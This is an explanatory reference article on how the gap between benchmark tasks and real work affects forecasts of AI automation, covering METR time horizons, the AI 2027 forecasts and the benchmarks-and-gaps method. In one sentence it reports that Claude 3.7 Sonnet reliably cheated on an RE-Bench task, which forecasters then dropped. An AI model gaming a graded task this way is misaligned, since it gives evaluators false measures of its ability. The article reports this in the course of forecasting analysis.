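# Difficulty gaps between benchmark tasks and real-world tasks in forecasting AI progress

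## How benchmark scores become forecasts, and what a difficulty gap is

In forecasts of AI progress, the difficulty gap is the difference between how well an AI system does on benchmark tasks and how well it does on real tasks that take a person equally long. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare models. Forecasters often extrapolate from benchmark results to estimate when AI will automate research, especially AI research. But benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained, clearly specified and automatically graded, while much of a researcher's work has vague goals, involves a large existing codebase, depends on colleagues, and gets feedback that can take months. If AI systems do worse at that kind of work, extrapolating directly from benchmarks will give dates that are too early. The size of this error depends on how large the gap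 is and whether it changes as models improve.

### Why forecasters use benchmarks

Forecasters use benchmarks partly because they lack alternatives. Evaluators can run a benchmark on each new model and compare its score with those of models several years old. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts built this way are badly misleading, but he grants that the forecasters had no data from real work to use instead.

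Raw scores extrapolate poorly, though. A percentage stops at 100, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that new benchmarks reach their ceiling ever faster. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a commentary on their paper, adds that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of AIs in 2035, because nobody has yet built a test hard enough for them. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems), replaced the percentage with the time a skilled person needs for a task. That scale has no ceiling in principle, and it can measure both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called the result "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's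 *Against the METR graph*).

### What the benchmarks contain

METR's measurements mainly use HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a suite of 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026). The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Each has instructions (usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs long), starting files, and a program that computes the score. In one task, which takes people about 56 minutes, the model must infer from example files how to convert data from one format to another, and write a Python script that does the conversion. The easiest tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, take people a minute or two, and the longest take many hours.

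RE-Bench is METR's set of seven machine-learning research-engineering tasks, each designed to take a human expert about eight hours. One task is to make a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data) run as fast as possible without changing what the script does. This task has no single right answer, and faster scripts score higher. Kwa and colleagues converted scores into successes and failures by setting the threshold at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

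SWE-bench Verified draws on maintenance work that programmers had already done. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and the text of an issue, which is a bug report or request from a user, and edits the code. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. One issue reports that a function in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, crashes on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test runs the function on exactly that expression. Most of the problems are small. Annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take over an hour.

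To select the 500 problems, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and the screening removed 68.3% of them. Annotators flagged 38.3% of the problems for an underspecified description and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution (many had both faults). The screening makes the test fairer, but it also removes vague requests, which working programmers have to deal with. Naam describes the same selection effect for benchmarks in general, since requiring that a machine can judge success favours clear-cut tasks.

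SWE-bench Verified no longer serves as a measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. Every leading model OpenAI checked could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, evidently from training data. The benchmark still matters for the difficulty gap because several comparisons between automatic tests and human judgement start from it.

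All three benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly and easily, for instance by running tests. Kwa and colleagues list further ways in which HCAST and RE-Bench differ from real work. The model does not have to coordinate or compete with other agents, it seldom has to ration a scarce resource, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment changes only when the model acts on it. METR calls such complications messiness and scores it from 0 to 16 by counting features like unclear goals, irreversible mistakes and changing environments. On HCAST, models did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict.

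### From scores to a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the models. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. The original study used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, except that RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours by design and some HCAST tasks have only an estimate.

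Next the models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. A scaffold, software that lets a model run commands and see what they return, connects the model to its working environment. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(success) = s(b(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

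Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds h and b. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and s(0) is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. With logarithms to base 2, the difference log₂ h − log₂ t is simply the number of doublings between the task and the horizon. (Kwa and colleagues leave the base open; another base only rescales b.)

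Suppose a model has h = 300 minutes and b = 0.6. A 60-minute task is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, or 2.32 doublings. Multiplying 2.32 by 0.6 gives 1.39, and s(1.39) is about 0.80, so the model should succeed on about 80% of such tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore about an hour. A b of 0.6 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

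To turn horizons into a forecast, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time, which was 207 days for models from 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). When extended, the line reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours), roughly the time a new employee needs to become useful, in mid-2029. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so the same method now gives earlier dates.

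The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can keep working. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its 2026 suite, in which only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of those 31.

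### The gap as a factor on the horizon

GPT-5's split record means that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Kwa and colleagues found more evidence of this when they compared each model's success on each task with the success predicted from the task's length. The differences correlated across models at 0.38, so different models tended to do better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. If features other than length make a task hard, and real work has more of them than a benchmark does, there will be a difficulty gap between the two.

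A small extension of the formula gives the gap a size. It is an illustration made for this reference, not part of METR's method. Let c be a penalty for the features that real tasks have and benchmark tasks lack:

P(success on a real task) = s(b(log₂ h − log₂ t) − c)

The probability is one half when b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = c, which gives t = h/2^(c/b). The horizon on real tasks is therefore h/k, where k = 2^(c/b). If c = 1.8 and b = 0.6, then c/b is 3 and k is 8, so the model with a 300-minute horizon on the benchmark has a 37.5-minute horizon on real tasks.

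| Human time for the task | Success on benchmark tasks | Success on real tasks (k = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 40% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 14% |
| 40 hours | 14% | 3% |

A real task is then as hard for the model as a benchmark task eight times as long. For example, the model has a 14% chance of success on both a five-hour real task and a forty-hour benchmark task.

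The definition compares tasks that take a person equally long, so the comparison depends on who is timed. METR's hired testers start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. Kwa and colleagues found that such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a handful of issues from METR's own code. A forecaster who times newcomers on benchmark tasks and experienced staff on real tasks will measure a large k even if the tasks are equally hard in every other way.

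What k does to a forecast depends on how it behaves over time.

**If k is constant**, the horizon on real tasks has the same doubling time as the benchmark horizon and reaches any given length log₂ k doublings later, or three doublings for k = 8. This delay can be small. In one projection, Kwa and colleagues started from o1, an OpenAI model with a 39-minute horizon, and assumed a doubling time of 218 days. The horizon reached one month 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon added only 0.6 years, whereas using a doubling time twice as long added 4.8 years.

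**If k grows**, real-world performance improves more slowly than the benchmark suggests, so the delay lengthens over time. Naam claims that this is happening. k could grow simply because longer tasks are messier, a correlation that Kwa and colleagues found within HCAST. Suppose the penalty starts at zero for one-minute tasks and rises by 0.2 with each doubling of task length. With b = 0.6, each doubling of the benchmark horizon then yields only 0.6/0.8, or three quarters, of a doubling on real tasks. As the benchmark horizon grows from five hours to a working month, k rises from about 4 to 10.

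A change in the task distribution, the mix of tasks that a benchmark or job draws from, can alter the trend even between two versions of the same benchmark. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The ratio of old to new horizon was 2.4 for GPT-4 and 0.64 for GPT-5. The margins of error are wide, and METR later corrected its estimates, but it thought the new tasks likely came from a slightly different distribution and reflected a slightly different trend.

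**Some tasks may have no k.** The formula assumes that the model succeeds half the time on some shorter task of the same kind, and that people can tell success from failure. Choosing a new research direction may meet neither condition. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added tasks that call for judgement to METR's measurements (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), and models remain weaker at these than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If part of a research job has no counterpart in the benchmark, forecasters can't use a longer benchmark horizon to predict when that part will be automated, and people may keep doing it after AI has taken over the rest.

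Forecasters who expect k to stay roughly constant conclude that the gap delays automation without changing the trend. Others break the gap into separate difficulties, such as large codebases or slow feedback, and estimate how long AI developers will need to overcome each one. Sceptics argue that real work is hard in ways that benchmarks leave out, so even a very long horizon would be weak evidence that AI can do a researcher's job.

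## The view that the gap delays automation but leaves the trend intact

Many forecasters accept that benchmark tasks are easier than real ones but still extrapolate from benchmarks because time horizons have grown exponentially. If the horizon doubles every few months, a benchmark that overstates it tenfold makes the forecast only a year or two too early, since tenfold growth takes three or four doublings.

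### How steady the trend has been

The trend has held since 2019, and the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026. The unchanged doubling time is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The straight line also fitted slightly less well than before. Growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run rate, which would shorten any delay.

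Other datasets also support this view. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from the published scores on nine benchmarks. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates a screen with mouse and keyboard, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with one doubling in about 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain. The individual estimates are noisy because many of the benchmarks have no measured human times. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect quick progress.

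The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. That would carry METR's trend into the early 2030s. The Project's forecasters say they would not confidently extrapolate the trend for thirty years.

### The delay formula

Let H be the benchmark horizon today, T its doubling time in months, and R the horizon an AI needs for some job. After m months the benchmark horizon is H × 2^(m/T). If the difficulty gap is a constant factor k, the horizon on real tasks at that time is H × 2^(m/T) / k. Setting each of these equal to R and solving for m gives the waiting time:

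On benchmark tasks: m = T × log₂(R/H)

On real tasks: m = T × log₂(R/H) + T × log₂ k

The delay is the difference between the two, **T × log₂ k**. It does not depend on H or R, so it is the same whether a job needs a horizon of a day or a year.

| k | Doublings (log₂ k) | Delay if T = 4 months | Delay if T = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 40 | 5.3 | 21 months | 37 months |
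| 100 | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

A gap twenty times as large makes the delay only about three times as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, relies on this relationship. It argues that even if the measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead within a decade to AI agents that can do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. At a seven-month doubling time, a factor of 10 adds a delay of about 23 months.

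The factors of 40 and 100 come from METR's comparison of computer use with software and reasoning. METR put computer use about two years behind, and the formula gives 21 to 27 months. These estimates should agree because the horizons in both domains were doubling at similar rates, as the formula requires. But the comparison is between two sets of benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the gap between benchmarks and real work behaves the same way. The delay is also longer where growth is slower. At the pace of Tesla's software, making up a factor of 40 would take almost nine years.

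The factor of 5 is the low end of another gap. Outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff to resolve issues in METR's own code. Forecasters who want AI to match experienced staff might add two to four doublings to account for this. A commenter on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* thinks this is too many, because the relative handicap shrinks as tasks get longer. An outsider may need weeks to learn a codebase, which adds far more to a ten-minute fix, in proportion, than to a month-long project. Someone without the background might take two months to do a one-month task, or six months in an especially hard field. The commenter would therefore add about one doubling, or seven months.

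### Raising the required horizon: AI 2027

Forecasters can also account for the gap by keeping the benchmark trend unchanged and requiring a longer horizon, kR instead of R. The arithmetic is the same. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) did this for the AI 2027 scenario when forecasting the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of the best AI company's engineers, far faster and more cheaply. Specifically, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

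The time-horizon-extension method starts from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes. It uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 on. The forecaster must then choose the horizon at which a superhuman coder becomes possible.

Eli Lifland reasoned that an AI that fairly consistently completes real-world tasks of six months should be able to automate large coding projects. Because METR's trend describes performance on HCAST, he converted this requirement to a hypothetical version of HCAST with much longer tasks and arrived at 10 years. He chose a longer time mainly because HCAST leaves out difficulties of real work, and he guessed that poor feedback was the most important of them. He also thought METR's human times were too long for this purpose, because the people METR timed were competent but not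 the best in the field, not always experts, and new to the code. However, HCAST scores some tasks more harshly than a real employer would, which is a reason to make the requirement shorter.

Going from six months to 10 years is a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, that adds about 19 months. Lifland was very unsure of the 10-year figure, giving an 80% interval of one month to 1,200 years. Even that range covers only 13.8 doublings, or a little over five years of calendar time.

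Nikola Jurkovic required a horizon of only 1.5 months. He pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of about 90 minutes, so an AI that reached that level might outperform people at many coding tasks. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research and development with a little input from colleagues. He regarded 10 years as a sensible upper bound. The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80, which would take 28 months to cover at their shared doubling time.

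The table below gives the waiting time from March 2025 for each requirement, assuming 2,000 working hours per year. It excludes their adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models, and any acceleration from AI doing AI research.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
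| 6 months (Lifland, real tasks) | 12.0 | 54 months | 32 months |
| 10 years (Lifland, extended HCAST) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The last column shows superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland gave it a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. This possibility and the acceleration from AI research explain why both got a median of 2027 from the model, earlier than steady doubling would allow.

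Superexponential growth also makes the gap matter much less. Lifland's factor of 20 adds 19 months to the forecast under steady doubling but only about five months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. At that rate, an infinite number of doublings would take 45 months, so no constant k, however large, could push the date past the end of 2028. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 10%. The main empirical support was the faster growth since 2024, which Lifland and Jurkovic said was based on few data points.

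In May 2025 Lifland revised the method. The new version made superexponential growth more likely as horizons lengthened and accounted better for diminishing returns to research. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because of the change to diminishing returns. He also put more weight on a second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, which estimates a separate time for each difficulty that the benchmark omits.

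### The AI Futures Model and its growth parameter

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model in December 2025. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, this happens when AI alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much coding done as human coders would without AI.

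The model uses time horizon to set how capable an automated coder must be. It starts with METR's trend, but relates the horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar date. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The forecaster chooses a required horizon, and the model extends the trend to find the effective compute needed to reach it. The model then simulates when a company will have that much effective compute, given the growth of its computing power and staff and the help it gets from its own AI.

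The difficulty gap affects the forecast through the time horizon required for automation. Lifland set his requirement at about 125 years, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's site. Nobody plans coding tasks that long, so the figure makes sense only as a point on an extended benchmark scale, like the 10 years in AI 2027. One reader thought it was too high because METR tests models with generic software, whereas a company could build tools that split a large project into small, checkable pieces. The person who replied agreed that it would be reasonable to lower the requirement a bit for this reason.

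The shape of the trend depends on the doubling difficulty growth factor, which is the ratio of the effort needed for one doubling of the horizon to the effort needed for the previous doubling. If the factor is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. Below 1, growth is superexponential, and above 1, each doubling is harder than the last.

Small changes in this factor matter because they compound. Suppose an AI has a five-hour horizon and needs one of 125 working years, and its next doubling takes four months. The horizon has to double 15.6 times, which takes 62 months if the factor is 1, 32 months if it is 0.9, and 91 months if it is 1.05. The full model is even more sensitive. According to a January 2026 METR note by one of the horizon paper's main authors, changing the growth factor alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The range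 is wide partly because the model assumes that computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, and more of the doublings fall in that period if they don't get easier.

The argument for a factor below 1 is mostly conceptual. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan and correct mistakes over a month already has most of the skills needed for two. The AI Futures Project argues from its expectation that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. If a model's horizon is the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person, such an AI has an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the trend must at some point rise faster than exponentially.

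A reader objected to this on the Project's site. The reader argued that a software engineer might do at most 10 years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI with a reliable 10-year horizon would already be superhuman. Its horizon could then keep doubling without ever becoming infinite, just as chess programs have kept improving since they overtook people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Project, defended the superexponential by arguing that an AI does better than a person in the first hours of a task, but the person gains more from each extra hour and eventually catches up. The horizon is the point where that happens. Once AI gains as much from extra time as people do, people never catch up, so the horizon is infinite. Kokotajlo still called it reasonable to combine an exponential trend with a lower required horizon, which users can do by setting the growth factor to 1.

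That disagreement is partly about definitions. METR scores an AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person. As Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged, an AI's horizon on that measure stays finite as long as its success rate keeps falling on longer tasks. The end-point argument therefore doesn't establish that METR's measured trend will bend upwards, or when such a bend would matter.

Thomas Kwa, first author of the horizon paper, doubts that anyone can estimate the growth factor well because time horizon is too poorly defined. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he offers a model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizon. It relates effective compute directly to the share of research tasks that AI can automate. The difficulty gap remains a problem because Kwa considers this relation for real tasks one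 of the two main uncertainties. His guesses imply that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% could take about 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

### What METR's author still defended in 2026

The January note, written by a METR author, stood by the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, and by the straight-line extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030. Neither depends much on the horizon estimate for any single model. Task lengths in the original study ranged over a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grew with task length would hardly have changed the doubling time. It also made little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

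Individual horizon estimates are much less certain. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He was also less sure about recent changes in the slope. The completion times for most of the longest tasks are estimates, and his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that a systematic error in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Forecasters who cite that acceleration as evidence for superexponential growth are relying on the weakest part of the data.

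He also warned against treating a horizon as a measure of how much work AI can take over. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not mean doubling the amount of work automated, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. Estimating the effect on research speed would require data on how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves.

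### When the delay stays fixed

The delay formula holds only if k stays constant, and METR's study of nine benchmarks could not settle whether it does. METR expected real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in every domain, but did not know by how much, or whether the difference was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress.

A difference in growth rate would have much larger effects. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the horizon on real tasks every seven. The ratio between them, k, then doubles about every nine months and grows roughly 14-fold in three years. Ten doublings take 40 months on the benchmark and 70 on real tasks, a delay of 30 months. The delay grows by three months with each doubling, reaching 60 months after twenty.

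Training on graded tasks could plausibly cause such a difference. AI companies train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, and any automatically graded benchmark task can serve as training material. The METR author wrote that a benchmark would overstate real-world performance unless evaluators made more realistic graded tasks than the companies do. If this training improves performance on graded tasks faster than on other work, k will grow. Missing background knowledge would tend to shrink k if, as the commenter argued, it matters less on longer tasks.

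The formula also works only if real work has a horizon, meaning that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. METR found exceptions even among benchmarks. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with a job's pay, which should roughly reflect the hours involved.

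Long projects are also difficult for this view because every task in METR's suite is self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. The METR author saw no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone, since the suite has no tasks in which the AI works back and forth with a person. Most jobs, METR notes, do not consist of well-defined tasks, so parts of them may have no k from which to calculate a delay.

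## The view that the gap can be broken into parts and timed

Some forecasters estimate how long each difference between a benchmark and a job will take to overcome, then add up the times, rather than combining all the differences into a single factor k. METR's paper introducing RE-Bench offers a starting list of four gaps between a top score on the benchmark and real AI research and development. Real projects take people much longer than eight hours (time horizon), involve far more code (engineering complexity), seldom come with a scoring program (feedback loops), and depend on other projects under way at the same time (parallel projects).

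Lifland and Jurkovic built AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps method on this list. They added the specialized skills needed for work at an AI company, the cost and speed requirements in their definition of a superhuman coder, and an allowance for unidentified gaps. The forecaster first estimates when a model will saturate RE-Bench, meaning it scores about as high as the best human could. The forecaster then estimates how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of AI progress and adds up the months. Finally, the forecaster shortens the total to account for AI speeding up its own development.

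### When a model saturates RE-Bench

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that RE-Bench scores its tasks on a common scale, where 0 is the result of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. The median person scores 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average of 1.5, which is higher than about 95% of human attempts. The AI may make many attempts and keep the best one (best-of-K), as long as the total costs no more than paying a person. The two considered this fair because people could also check their scores as they worked.

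They used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one about scaling laws because a model can do well on it by luck, and taking the best of K attempts would turn that luck into a high score. They dropped another, on designing a language model under restrictions, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

To estimate the saturation date, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time:

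score(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when the score reaches half of L, and r sets how steeply the curve rises. The best score at the time was about 0.6, too low to estimate the ceiling from the data, so they assumed a value of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The resulting curve reaches 1.5 in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifts that date by about half a year.

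A ceiling below 1.5 would mean that no model ever saturates the benchmark. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the AI 2027 forecasts. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve had already almost stopped rising. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense when reference solutions score 1.0. The best score has now passed 1.1, which shows that 0.5 was too low.

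The simulation uses a range of dates that each forecaster chose based on judgement as well as the curve, rather than the curve's date itself. In titotal's view, the write-up should have made this much clearer. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates, used the same range as Lifland.

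### The seven gaps

Each milestone includes the previous one and adds a difficulty, so an AI has to reach them in order. The size of a gap is the extra time an AI needs after reaching the earlier milestones, not the time it would need to solve the added difficulty from scratch. The table gives the median estimates of Lifland and Jurkovic and of two professional forecasters at FutureSearch, in months at the 2024 pace of progress.

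| Gap | Milestone | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 80% success on one-month software projects with clear instructions and tests, changing up to 10,000 lines in files of up to 20,000 lines in total, at human cost and speed | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same, but changing over 20,000 lines in files of over 500,000 lines in total | 3 | 3 | 11 |
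| Feedback loops | The same, but with no tests and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | The same, but on separate projects whose codebases have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The same, but on the exact projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same, but with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
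| Unknown others | Superhuman coder | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data only for time horizon and for cost and speed. They estimated the other gaps much less rigorously.

For the time-horizon gap, Lifland guessed that a model averaging 1.5 on RE-Bench would succeed on about 60% of eight-hour tasks. Requiring 80% success shortens the tasks by a factor of about 3.5, so he used a starting horizon with a midpoint of 2.7 hours. The target has a midpoint of about 90 hours, a little over two working weeks, although the milestone is defined by projects of about a month. Going from 2.7 to 90 hours takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months each. The simulation draws all of these numbers from wide ranges, and its median for Lifland is 18 months.

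Lifland's starting horizon of 2.7 hours conflicts with METR's trend. According to titotal, Lifland's median saturation date was about 1.8 years away. If the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, it would grow from 15 minutes to about seven hours in that time. The AI Futures Project welcomed this analysis and agreed that the method should perhaps not include RE-Bench, which it said was partly left over from a version of the model older than METR's horizon paper. Starting at seven hours has only a modest effect on the forecast, removing 1.4 doublings, or about four months.

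The engineering-complexity estimate also comes from METR's tasks. Saturating RE-Bench takes about 250 changed lines in files that total 500 lines. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that both numbers grow in proportion to task length, so they put a one-month project at 10,000 changed lines in files totaling 20,000. Such a project is 20 times as long, so proportional growth would actually give half those numbers. The next milestone doubles the changed lines and makes the surrounding files 25 times as large. Lifland treated this as a fourfold increase in total code, or two doublings at three months each. He then halved the six months to three, reasoning that AI should adapt to larger codebases faster if nothing else about the task gets harder.

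Both forecasters considered parallel projects and specialization minor parts of the gap. Lifland thought that an AI capable of very long tasks in large codebases would already have most of the skills needed to handle several projects at once. Jurkovic noted that companies can easily fine-tune a model for their internal tasks.

Cost and speed is a different sort of requirement because it concerns how cheaply and quickly an AI does work it can already do. In December 2025 Lifland acknowledged that he had made a mistake in his estimate by not counting speed and the number of copies separately. If a 30-fold gain in speed is equivalent to 900 (30²) times as much parallel labour, then having 30 times as many copies brings the required increase to 27,000-fold. On this basis, the estimate would be about nine months using RE-Bench data and about 22 months using Epoch AI's data on falling prices, compared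 with his original 6.9 months.

The gaps other than time horizon and cost and speed correspond roughly to the factor k. They add up to 17.6 months for Lifland, 10.6 for Jurkovic and 48.4 for FutureSearch. At 4.5 months per doubling, these delays are equivalent to k values of about 15, 5 and 1,700. Lifland favoured the benchmarks-and-gaps method because it models the gaps explicitly, but his 17.6 months is close to the 19 months he added in the time-horizon method by raising the required horizon from six months to 10 years.

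### Why the medians do not simply add up

The medians for the separate gaps don't add up to the median for the total, because the estimates are lopsided. A gap with a median of six months can take at most six months less than that, but it can take several years more. Lifland's 80% interval for feedback loops runs from 0.8 to 45 months. On the lognormal distribution he used, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, the median is 6 months but the average is about 21.

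Suppose there are only two gaps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months to close. Each has a median of 6 months, so the medians add up to 12. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72 months. Their median is 37, because a single slow gap makes the total long. The more gaps there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow.

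Correlation weakens this effect. If both gaps in the example always took the same time, the total would be 2, 12 or 72 months, with a median of 12. Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, because if one gap is hard for an AI, the others probably are too. The median totals in their simulation should therefore be higher than the sums in the table, but by less than if the gaps were independent.

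### Estimating the feedback-loops gap

Agents working on RE-Bench can run the scoring program whenever they like, and they do so about ten times as often as human experts. At the feedback-loops milestone they have no tests at all. Lifland estimated the size of this gap by multiplying three ranges:

1. Removing best-of-K and intermediate feedback would set AI back by 1 to 18 months.
2. That change covers only 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so the full distance is 2 to 20 times as large. (He wrote 2 to 10, but only 20 fits both the 5% and his final result.)
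3. Learning to do huge coding projects will already have covered 50% to 90% of the distance, which leaves 10% to 50%.

Each of these ranges is a guess, but the calculation is consistent. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are 4.2 months, 6.3 and 0.22, and their product is 6 months. If the three ranges are independent lognormal distributions, the product has an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months, which is the interval Lifland used.

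Jurkovic estimated that best-of-K is worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench and accounts for about a third of the gap, which would make the whole gap 12 to 24 months. He expected an AI that can do very long projects to have already closed about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months.

He also looked for evidence in METR's comparison of messier and less messy tasks, since poor feedback is part of what makes a task messy. He took the best success rate on the messier tasks and looked up when models had first reached that rate on the less messy ones.

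| Task length | Best success rate on messier tasks | When models passed that rate on cleaner tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | About 60% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | November 2023 (a version of GPT-4) | 15 months |
| Over 1 hour | About 10% (o1, December 2024) | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 7 months |

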